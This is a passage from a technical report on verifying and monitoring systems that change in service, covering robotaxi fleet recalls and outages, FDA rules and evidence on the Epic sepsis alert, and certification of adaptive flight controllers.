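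When remote help fails, the next fallback is often the emergency services. Blasting News reports at least six occasions on which police or firefighters had to move a stuck Waymo during an emergency. In one, a car could not get past traffic slowed by a roadside fire, even with remote assistance. A highway patrol officer drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call. San Francisco's head of emergency management told a hearing in March 2026 that using responders this way was unsustainable.

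### One fault in a whole fleet

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis belonging to the technology company Baidu stopped on major roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that 80 to 100 cars stopped after losing their connection to Baidu's cloud platform. The lost connection triggered their minimal-risk response, which was to stop where they were. Several following cars ran into them, and some passengers waited for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system failure", according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

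The San Francisco cars were waiting for answers, while those in Wuhan had lost contact. In both cities, a shared condition triggered the same fallback in many cars at once, which a failure rate per car doesn't show. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars stops for an hour once in every 1,000 hours. If the stops are unrelated, about one car is stationary at any moment. If they share a cause, all 1,000 cars stop in the same hour and none stop in the other 999. The average is the same, but only the second case can block a city's ring road.

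A draft Chinese mandatory standard, completed in June 2026, requires a car to carry out a reasonable control strategy by itself when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. Much depends on what counts as "reasonable", since the Wuhan cars did respond by themselves, by stopping. To verify a better response, a manufacturer would have to cut the connection to a car on an elevated road or in fast traffic, and to many simulated cars at once. China began authorising robotaxis again in July after a suspension of several months (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*).

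Waymo's 2026 recalls involved faults in software that its cars shared:

| Recall | Cars | What went wrong | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | Cars detected standing water on faster roads and slowed, but might not stop | Tighter weather restrictions and map changes |
| June | 3,871 | Cars drove into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times | No freeway driving until a repair was ready |
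| November | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes and did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update, with freeway driving suspended |

In the flooding case, the detector worked but the response was too weak. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that an empty car came to an impassable flooded stretch of road on 20 April. A test that counted only detections would have recorded this case as a success.

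The freeway cases look more like missed detections. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) says that the planned repair would let cars detect and avoid construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars had driven past ramp-closure signs. The problem returned in November, which suggests that the earlier repair did not cover every way of closing a road. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a car that tried to pass a police vehicle that was weaving across the lanes to hold traffic back.

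*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) notes that California banned Waymo from its freeways before the November recalls. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. This was graceful degradation of the whole service, because Waymo gave up the roads where the fault was most dangerous and kept operating on the others. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

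Shared software also makes repairs faster. Waymo sent an interim update to every affected car on the day of the flooding incident. A faulty update could spread just as quickly, so a company has reason to test each release on a few cars first.

If each car learned on its own on the road, a wrong lesson would stay in that car. But the cars would no longer be identical, so a successful test or repair of one car would be weaker evidence about the others. If the cars pooled what they learned, a wrong lesson could reach the whole fleet without going through the checks now done before each release.

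## Medical software that is updated in use: finding and removing faults

Like robotaxi companies, makers of medical software mostly retrain their models between releases. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, manufacturers have also been able to get planned changes approved in advance, together with the device, through a predetermined change control plan.

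### Approving changes in advance

The FDA described what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The right-hand column applies the plan's three parts to a hypothetical product that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays.

| Part | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it, how often it will happen, and whether it is automatic and the same at every site | Retrain once a year on new X-rays from the same types of scanner |
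| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer collects data, retrains, tests against preset criteria and releases the result | Release only if the software finds 90% of cases at hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol deals with the risks | Most new X-rays will come from large hospitals, so test small ones separately |

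FDA recommends a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A new version that follows the protocol and meets the criteria can go to hospitals without another review. If the manufacturer releases a version that fails the criteria, shipping the device would generally be unlawful. The plan is optional, as FDA staff explained in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025). Without one, the manufacturer submits each significant change separately. FDA (2025) reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts, and that version is current.

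The plan can also cover updates that the software makes by itself, from continuous learning to updates a year or more apart. FDA says only that it "will consider" such plans. It suggests that manufacturers set guardrails on the range of automatic updates and discuss them with the agency beforehand. A guardrail might limit how far an alert threshold can move, much as NASA capped the weights of the F-15 network. It would limit the damage from a wrong update but would not reveal that the update was wrong.

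That makes monitoring important. FDA's guidance asks for real-world monitoring plans "as applicable" within the modification protocol, but the guidance is not binding. Manufacturers are bound by their own authorised plans and by FDA's general quality rules, which from February 2026 largely follow the international standard ISO 13485. A manufacturer that wants to withdraw a bad update quickly would do well to include the return to an earlier version in its plan, with tests for that step, because FDA assesses changes outside the plan under its ordinary rules, which may require a new submission. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study that found surveillance plans for only 9% of the AI tools registered with FDA.

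In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to regulate devices built on generative AI. The paper sets no requirements (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). But according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That would be safe only if monitoring finds faults quickly.

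### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a model that scored hospital patients for their risk of sepsis and alerted staff when the score was high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which did not learn in use.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan on 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations. The model's alert missed 67% of these cases, although it went off in 18% of all hospitalizations. Only 2 or 3 of every 18 patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff had to check about eight patients to find one case, a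 rate at which they learn to ignore the alert.

The team also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the university considered imprecise. A model that passes its developer's test can therefore fail a hospital's because the two tests define sepsis differently.

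These patients were not unusual, so a novelty detector would have been little help. In spring 2020, the patients did change. The University of Michigan paused the alert in April, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the number of alerts three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case in each of four health systems:

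| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the share of patients with an alert would still have risen to 14%. The other seven percentage points of the increase came from additional alerts. The study did not measure how many alerts were correct. Even correct alerts might have been of little use, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis mainly for bacterial infections.

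Pausing the alert was a crude repair that left staff to rely on their own judgement, as they had before 2018. The repair was quick because nurses could see that there were too many alerts without waiting to learn which patients had sepsis, which is not possible when the fault is too many missed cases.

### Version 2

Both studies describe the first version of the model. Epic released a second in November 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. One suspected weakness of the first was its use of antibiotic orders as an input, which meant it partly detected what doctors already suspected. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set the threshold at each site so the alert would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

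| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site, but the 60% leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so the team excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. If they are counted as misses, the alert caught only 42% to 54% of cases.

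False alarms are still frequent. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUC of 0.86 when it judged the model once per patient, but 0.62 when it judged every score, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. A patient who stays for two weeks can trigger many alerts, and judging the model once per patient hides most of the false ones.

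The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia, so a threshold tested at one hospital may be badly wrong at another. Hospitals can also keep using a faulty version after the developer has fixed the product. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations used version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 still used version 1. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a test of version 1 in two county emergency departments, had concluded that alerting on patients at random would have been about as good by some measures.

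### Why faults take so long to find

A hospital can tell whether a prediction was right only after the outcome is known and recorded. Then it needs enough cases to distinguish a fault from bad luck. Suppose an alert that used to catch 60% of cases gets worse after an update. A simple statistical test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the change needs about this many cases:

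| Share of cases caught falls to | Cases needed | Large centre, 11 cases a day | Small hospital, 2 cases a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37 | 3 to 4 days | 4 months |
| 55% | 600 | 8 weeks | Almost 6 years |

Michigan recorded about 11 cases a day in the 2026 study. The small hospital would notice only the worst faults unless it pooled its data with others.

Treatment makes the problem harder, because a useful alert changes the outcomes by which people judge it. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will develop sepsis if nobody intervenes. The alert goes off for 240 patients, including 60 of the 100. Doctors treat them early and prevent half of the 60 cases. The hospital's records then give a misleading picture:

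| | Without treatment | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 100 | 70 |
| Share of cases caught | 60% | 43% |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 25% | 12.5% |

An unchanged model can appear to have become much worse because its alerts prompted treatment that prevented the outcomes it predicted. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured this effect in simulations. When the alert raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the share of cases caught appeared about 40% lower than it was, and the share of correct alerts about 65% lower. They warn that a hospital might respond by updating or abandoning a model that works.

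With sepsis, the bias can also go the other way. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing. An alert can prompt those orders. If it does so for 20 patients whose organs are failing for another reason, the records will include 20 extra cases, all of them caught. If treatment prevented nothing, the alert would appear to catch 80 of 120 cases, or 67%. The same alert could thus appear to catch 43% or 67% of cases when the true figure is 60%. The team checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new model was introduced, and found no significant difference.

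Retraining a model on records of patients whose treatment it influenced can make it underestimate the risk to untreated patients. Suppose patients with a certain pattern of blood results have a 50% risk of sepsis, and the model alerts doctors when the risk is above 30%. Doctors treat these patients, and only 25% develop sepsis. A model retrained on the new records estimates the risk at 25% and stops alerting. Doctors no longer treat these patients early, so the risk returns to 50%. The next retraining may restore the alert and start the cycle again.

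Hospitals could avoid the bias by withholding alerts from some patients at random, but that might deprive them of timely treatment. Ansari and colleagues instead propose estimating how many cases the alert prevented and adding them back:

share caught = 1 − missed cases / (recorded cases + prevented cases)

In the example, this gives 1 − 40/(70 + 30), or 60%, which is correct. The missed cases need no correction as long as the alert affects only the patients it flags. The number of prevented cases is hard to estimate. It depends on how well the treatment works and how much more often doctors gave it because of the alert. Estimating it from records requires data on everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and no test can confirm that the records include all of it. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it does not yet fit a sepsis score that changes every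 15 minutes.

### Updating a model when the data drift

Another approach is to look for changes in the data without waiting for outcomes. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried this on records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained a model on data from 2010 to 2018 to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, then replayed the data from March 2019 to August 2020 day by day as if the model were in service.

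The drift detector used a statistical test to check whether the model's outputs for the last 14 days of patients came from the same distribution as its outputs for earlier patients. It raised no alarm for the pandemic period as a whole, but it did for April 2020, during the first wave. In separate tests of changes in laboratory practice, an upgrade to one heart test caused no detectable shift, but changes in how often one hospital ordered two other blood tests did. After those changes, the AUC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. Several other groups of patients were also affected, and an average over all patients could have hidden these effects.

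The team then let the detector trigger retraining, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals regardless of drift. The best settings allowed an update every 120 days, using data from the previous 60 days to account for late outcomes. Training for longer made the model forget what it had learned earlier and fit the recent data too closely.

During the pandemic, the updated model outperformed one that never changed, but the published gain in AUC, 0.44, is hard to believe. Since the AUC cannot exceed 1, a gain that large means the unchanged model fell to 0.56 or below, close to guessing, although it had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on the reported diagnosis groups. It is more credible that updating helped than that it helped this much. The team also seems to have chosen the settings on the same 18 months it used to measure the benefit, which would make the gain look larger. Since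 this was a replay, the model's predictions never influenced anyone's treatment, so the study could not show the feedback that misleads retraining in a working hospital.

### Testing the removal of a fault

A manufacturer can test how quickly it would find a bad update by using a copy of the system. It can replay patient records through the copy, install an update with a known fault, such as a laboratory value in the wrong units, and time how long the monitoring takes to raise an alarm. The replay has to release each outcome only when the hospital would have received it, or detection will look faster than it would be in service.

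The company must also decide which version to restore. Suppose it updates the sepsis model every four weeks, and one update lowers the share of cases caught from 60% to 55%. Even at the large centre, detecting the fault takes eight weeks, plus perhaps two more for the records to be complete. By then the company has released two more versions, probably trained partly on records made while the faulty one was in use. Going back one version would leave the fault in place, so the company has to keep at least three earlier versions and be able to tell which was the last good one.

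An old version may also no longer suit the hospital. In Toronto, a model saved before the change in blood tests would have received different data afterwards. A verifier should therefore check how the saved version performs on current patients, not only how it performed when the company approved it. The hospital can do this by keeping the saved version running in the background. The four health systems in the 2026 study did so with version 1 of the sepsis model, which kept calculating scores that staff did not see. The comparison is imperfect because the visible version influences treatment, and therefore the records used to judge both versions.

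Restoring an earlier version corrects future alerts but not the decisions staff have already made. Suppose the share of cases caught falls from 60% to 40%, and the records take two weeks to complete. The large centre finds the fault after about 18 days and misses about 40 more patients than it would have without the fault. The small hospital needs almost five months but misses only about 8 more. Most of the large centre's extra misses occur during the two-week wait, so recording outcomes faster would help it more than a better statistical test.

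To find these patients, the hospital needs a log of each score, the version that produced it and what staff did next. It can then rescore the affected patients with the restored version and review those whose results change. For sepsis, this review will usually come too late, but a hospital could still call back a patient whose cancer screening result was wrong. The hospital also has to mark the records from that period so that nobody trains the next version on them without correcting them. A verifier can test the log by picking past alerts at random and checking that the hospital can reproduce them.

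Finally, the repair needs the same scrutiny as any other update. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated an update that most hospitals would welcome. The original model ranked emergency patients by risk using their vital signs and similar data, and the update added laboratory results. Three hours after arrival, some patients had no results yet. The team compared the update with ordinary retraining on the old inputs, putting the 20% of patients with the highest risk on an alert list each time. These are the shares of patients without laboratory results who were later admitted to the hospital and who appeared on the list:

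| | Retrained on old inputs | Updated with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital (78,475 visits) | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| Second hospital (100,000 stays) | 22.6% | 4.9% |

The update caught more patients overall, so it would have passed a test of overall accuracy. But seriously ill patients who had not yet been tested dropped off the list, although nothing about them had changed. The team wrote down its hypotheses in advance and then confirmed the effect at the second hospital. Using separate alert thresholds for patients with and without test results recovered most or all of the loss with almost no drawback.

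Siddappa and colleagues also compared the old and new models on pairs of patients in which one had the outcome and the other did not. They counted how many of the old model's correct rankings the new model kept and how many of the old model's mistakes it fixed. A verifier needs both numbers, because an exact copy of the old model would keep every correct ranking but fix nothing, while an update that fixes many mistakes may also introduce new ones in cases where doctors had learned to trust the old model.

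The release criteria also need a fixed point of comparison. If each update may catch one percentage point fewer cases than the version before it, ten updates can lose ten points while passing every test. FDA guards against a similar decline when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with one already on the market. The comparison must use the older device as it was before any changes under its plan. A manufacturer can apply the same rule to its own updates by testing each against both the version FDA originally reviewed and the one now in use.

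## What certification asks of systems that learn

Medical regulators have a procedure for changes to software in use, and FDA will at least consider automatic updates. Aviation regulators have nothing comparable for a controller that learns in flight. A manufacturer who wants to certify such a controller has to start from standards for software that does not change.

### Testing against known answers

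The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Engineers following it write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and test the code against results they worked out beforehand. If the requirement is to move the elevator 2 degrees when the pilot asks for 4 degrees of pitch per second, the tester enters 4 and expects 2.

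The tester cannot work out the result from the request alone when the controller divides the request by a learned estimate, as in the frozen-sensor example at the start of this report. For the same request, an estimate of 2 gives 2 degrees of elevator and an estimate of 0.5 gives 8. Either can be right, depending on the condition of the aircraft.

Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) examined this problem for the FAA in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, although their conclusions are not FAA policy. They point out that learned values are real numbers, so there are infinitely many possible settings even within a narrow range. Review, testing and conventional analysis cannot show that the software meets its requirements in all of them. Testers also often cannot observe which setting the software has reached, so they do not know what output to expect.

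Rounding the numbers does not help much. The F-15's learning networks had 23 inputs, each with its own weight. If engineers divided the range of each weight into only ten parts, they would have 10²³ combinations to test, which would take about 3 billion years at a million tests a second.

Testers of ordinary software avoid this by grouping inputs that the code treats alike. If a program applies the same rule to every altitude above 10,000 feet, a few altitudes can represent the rest. Testers also measure how much of the code the tests have exercised. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted to do the same for learned settings, but there was no way to group them or to measure how many the tests had covered.

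In *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software*, a University of York study of adaptive flight control, Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues (2007) note that the program that runs a neural network is ordinary deterministic code. A manufacturer could develop it to the strictest level of the software standard DO-178B. That would verify the program but not show how the aircraft will behave, because the behaviour comes from what the network has learned.

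Wilkinson and colleagues therefore treat the problem mainly as one of writing better requirements. A requirement can describe a property that must hold whatever the software has learned. For example, if the estimate must stay between 1 and 4, a request for 4 degrees per second must produce between 1 and 4 degrees of elevator, and a tester can check this without knowing the estimate. Engineers can also try to prove such properties with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for reasoning about every possible state of a program. DO-178C and its supplements give manufacturers more scope to replace tests with this kind of analysis.

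Keeping the elevator between 1 and 4 degrees supports only the weaker claim that the response stays within limits, not that the aircraft responds well. Someone still has to show that the aircraft is safe everywhere within those limits.

### One failure in a billion hours

US and European rules for large aircraft require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which regulators' guidance interprets as about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The figure comes from accident statistics. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate among them.

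Less severe failures have looser targets. The severity also determines the design assurance level, which sets how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the software. The table gives the conventional targets and how well a detector used alone would have to perform to meet each one. It assumes, as in the earlier example, that the aircraft meets a dangerous novelty once in 10,000 hours, and that every miss leads to a failure of the stated severity.

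| Severity of failure | Assurance level | Target per flight hour | Highest tolerable miss rate | Examples needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001% | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 10% | 29 |
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | Any | None |

(The number of examples is for 95% confidence and assumes that they are independent.)

If the examples had to come from normal operation, a detector guarding against catastrophe would need to go 3 billion flight hours without a miss. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many. Rarer novelties would not shorten this time, because they would allow a higher miss rate but each example would take longer to collect.

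The best image detector in the sorting-machine tests missed 20% of non-food objects. With that miss rate, dangerous novelties would have to occur no more than once in 200 million hours to keep undetected ones to one in a billion hours. A designer who could show that dangerous novelties were that rare would have little need for the detector.

Combining a detector with a limit on the damage greatly reduces the testing needed. The catastrophic target can be met if the detector misses at most about one novelty in 300 and the limit fails to contain at most about one in 300 of those misses. Supporting each figure takes about 950 examples, or 1,900 in total instead of 300,000, although the confidence that both figures hold is only about 90%. This reduction disappears if the detector and the limit tend to fail on the same novelties.

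A high assurance level cannot make up for a poor detector. Level A development would give good evidence that the code carries out the detector's calculation correctly, but the detector would still miss the same objects. Engineers do not normally assign software a failure rate. They choose an assurance level and treat remaining mistakes in the code as design errors. A detector's misses differ from these errors because they occur even when the code is correct.

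The rules also do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A detector with a known blind spot can break this rule. If it cannot recognise a sensor frozen at zero in level flight, and nothing else limits the learning, one broken sensor could be enough to lose the aircraft.

### Two ways to argue that an adaptive controller is safe

A manufacturer can present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Alexander and colleagues sketched the arguments a safety case for an adaptive flight controller might contain. They divided an aircraft's behaviour into normal, abnormal but safe, and unsafe. An adaptive controller is useful mainly because it can keep an aircraft safe in conditions where a conventional controller would not, such as after wing damage.

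The team offered two alternative arguments about the moment when the aircraft's condition changes. In one, the system can detect or infer every change that matters for safe control, and responds by changing how it controls the aircraft. The manufacturer then has to show three things:

- The sensors can reveal the boundary of safe control, such as an approaching stall.
- The controller switches quickly enough to act before the aircraft becomes unsafe.
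- False activations of the abnormal mode are acceptably rare.

In the other argument, the system cannot detect such changes reliably, so it has to work without doing so. The manufacturer must show that the adaptive controller, using only the aircraft's measured response, can fly it in every condition. There is no switch to test, but the adaptive controller has authority throughout every flight, whether or not the aircraft is damaged.

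The choice affects how much evidence certification requires, as well as what kind. Suppose that serious damage occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and that the aircraft lands within an hour of the damage. Suppose also that a failure of the adaptive controller would be catastrophic and is equally likely on a healthy aircraft and a damaged one.

| Design | Share of flight time under adaptive control | Tolerable failures per hour of adaptive control | Failure-free hours needed at 95% confidence |
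|---|---|---|---|
| Switches on only after damage | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| Also switches on by mistake for an hour in every 1,000 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| Always on | 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

A simulator might supply 30,000 hours of testing, but not 3 billion, so a manufacturer who chooses an always-on controller has to rely much more on proof. Choosing detection avoids this only if false activations are rare. In this example, one false activation every 1,000 hours increases the necessary testing a hundredfold.

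Missed damage matters less here than a novelty detector's misses did in the earlier examples, where a miss did harm by letting bad data into the learning process. In this design the detector switches the adaptive controller on, so a miss leaves the pilot with the conventional controller, which the aircraft would have had anyway. Misses reduce the benefit without adding a new danger, unless the designers rely on adaptation, for example by fitting a smaller tail.

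Alexander and colleagues thought detection looked preferable at first sight. The advantage of doing without it is that losing some sensors would not matter, but only if the aircraft can fly without them. They also expected fast switching to be particularly difficult for a controller that learns in flight, since it has to detect the change and then learn what to do.

They also considered limits. A manufacturer can argue either that the adaptive controller stays within safe bounds by design, or that a separate monitor keeps it there by modifying its commands. They suspected that limits on individual control surfaces would get in the way, because saving a damaged aircraft may require extreme movements of the surfaces that still work, so they preferred limits on the motion of the whole aircraft. In the F-15 tests, however, the monitor that acted only on excessive motion reacted too late to a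 simulated hardover.

The York team called these arguments tentative. Engineers usually derive standard arguments from successful safety cases, but in 2007 no such cases existed for adaptive flight controllers, so the team worked from first principles.

### Five objectives for an adaptive controller

Nine years later, Wilkinson and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center and the aerospace company Honeywell turned similar ideas into five safety objectives, with techniques for meeting each. They had an adaptive flight control system in mind.

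**Stable learning by design.** During development, engineers prove that learning is stable and settles on an answer. They also record the proof's assumptions, the permitted range of learned values and the longest time that learning may take. The assumptions matter because many proofs assume continuous change, while a computer works in steps. Suppose a learning rule reduces an error at a rate of 50 times the error per second. In continuous time, the error dies away almost at once. But a computer that updates 20 times a second subtracts 2.5 times the error at each step, so an error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, and keeps growing. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend modelling digital systems in discrete steps.

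**Stability in flight.** The aircraft must check that the proof still applies. Techniques for this include limits on inputs and learned values, NASA's Confidence Tool, and a "real-time stability/convergence monitor with recovery logic". The monitor triggers recovery if it observes instability, if an assumption of the proof no longer holds, or if the computer runs short of processing capacity. Checking assumptions can let a monitor raise an alarm before the aircraft becomes unstable.

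The adaptive controller should be in command only when the aircraft needs it. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest switching it on and off using systems that monitor the aircraft's health and tools that estimate how far to trust the network. This is the York argument based on detection, so it needs the same evidence about speed and false activations.

Turning adaptation on or off must not jolt the aircraft. One technique is a fader, which moves gradually from one controller's command to the other's. If the conventional controller commands 2 degrees of elevator and the adaptive one commands 8, a sudden switch moves the elevator 6 degrees at once, while a two-second fade moves it 3 degrees per second. But if the adaptive command is wrong, a slow fade prolongs its effect, and one second after the alarm the elevator is still at 5 degrees. Designers may therefore need a slow fade when adaptation starts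 and a much faster one when it stops.

Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest letting the network learn before it takes control, which avoids having to shake the aircraft deliberately to produce useful data. But the network may learn improperly during quiet flight, when the data are mostly noise.

**No learning from noise.** Learning should pause when the commands and responses contain too little information. The suggested techniques are dead bands, which do the same job as the dead zones on the F-15, and Bayesian methods that update the learned values only when the data justify it. But in the F-15 tests, a dead zone prevented the network from correcting a weight that was contributing to an oscillation. A manufacturer would need evidence that ignoring small errors does not leave wrong learned values in place.

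Sorted by the four ways of dealing with faults, the objectives are uneven:

| Way of dealing with faults | What the five objectives provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Proofs of stable learning, input limits, adaptation only when appropriate, no learning from noise | Protection against plausible but false data, such as a frozen sensor |
| Removal | Monitors that detect unstable learning | A way to undo a wrong update and check the result |
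| Tolerance | Limits on learned values, recovery after an alarm, safe switching | Evidence that the recovery works on a damaged aircraft |
| Forecasting | Nothing directly | Miss rates, false alarm rates and the frequency of the events behind them |

The gap under removal is easy to overlook because switching to a conventional controller is called "recovery", even though it leaves the wrong values in the network. A complete list would require the system to save an approved set of values, restore it after improper learning, and keep the network off until a check succeeds.

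The lack of forecasting matters more to a certifier. An aircraft could meet all five objectives with a monitor that misses a third of dangerous events, because none of the objectives sets an error rate. Wilkinson and colleagues do require a safety assessment first, before system design and software assurance, and the error rates would have to come from that assessment. But the York team had expected that conventional probability methods would not apply to every condition an adaptive controller might meet.

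Wilkinson and colleagues also noted that they had not established how the controller could meet every DO-178C objective, and that tools were lacking to show that the final machine code met its requirements and always finished on time. They recommended trying the whole approach on a real adaptive system. Despite these gaps, they concluded that the existing regulations could accommodate adaptive systems without major change.

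### Where the rules stood in 2026

The FAA's roadmap treats learned and learning systems differently. For learned AI, the FAA expects its existing regulations on aircraft equipment to be adequate, but not its software guidance. Those regulations require a manufacturer to show that equipment does its job and that its failures have acceptable consequences, whatever technology it uses. Individual projects can agree on methods with the agency while standards are being developed.

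For systems that keep learning, the FAA says that safety assurance has to be part of the learning process or of the operating environment. It suggests new regulations may be necessary, for example to require "active monitoring of performance or recurrent certification". Recurrent certification would presumably mean inspecting a system again after it has changed. This could catch slow drift between inspections, but it would not prevent a network from learning something dangerous in the two seconds after a wing is damaged.

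EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal gives the industry technical guidance in line with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular parts of aviation.

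In June 2026 EASA (2026) also released a draft extension of its technical guidance. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Neither addition permits learning in flight. A manufacturer can train a controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze it before release, but EASA's announcement of the draft describes no way to certify a controller that keeps learning afterwards.

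In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants how degraded performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour are "detected and managed after deployment". The agency also wants a workable human role that includes alerts, override and recovery, and warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. These are sensible questions for a learning system, but EASA attaches no maximum miss rate or time limit for recovery to them.

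The industry standard is more explicit. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which develops standards for European aviation, have been working on it together since 2019. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft, lists three main restrictions:

- It covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with correct answers.
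- Learning must finish before the system enters service, which limits risk by "preventing online learning".
- Manufacturers cannot use it for functions that need an assurance level above C.

The first round of voting produced about 1,800 comments. The committee had planned to publish in June 2026, but its page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, later gave a target of 31 December 2026 and still listed the document as a draft. A second edition is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

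| Organisation | Main document | Position on learning in flight |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Roadmap, 2024 | A research topic that may need new regulations |
| EASA | First proposed rules, 2025, and draft guidance, 2026 | No announced route to certification |
| SAE and EUROCAE | Draft of ARP6983/ED-324 | Excluded |

None of these documents gives a manufacturer a way to certify learning in flight, though this is not quite a legal ban. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that following a recognised standard is one acceptable way to comply with US regulations, and that applicants may propose others. ASTM's standard on runtime assurance might support such a proposal, since it pairs a function too complex to certify by ordinary means with a verified backup. But the applicant would have no precedent and would have to persuade the regulator on almost every point.

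The most specific requirements for monitoring and fallback come from the 2016 FAA study. Wilkinson and colleagues want each learned value "constrained to a known and verifiable range", with "detection and fallback" if it leaves that range. This is a useful minimum, although a value can be dangerously wrong while still in range.

### Barring learning in flight

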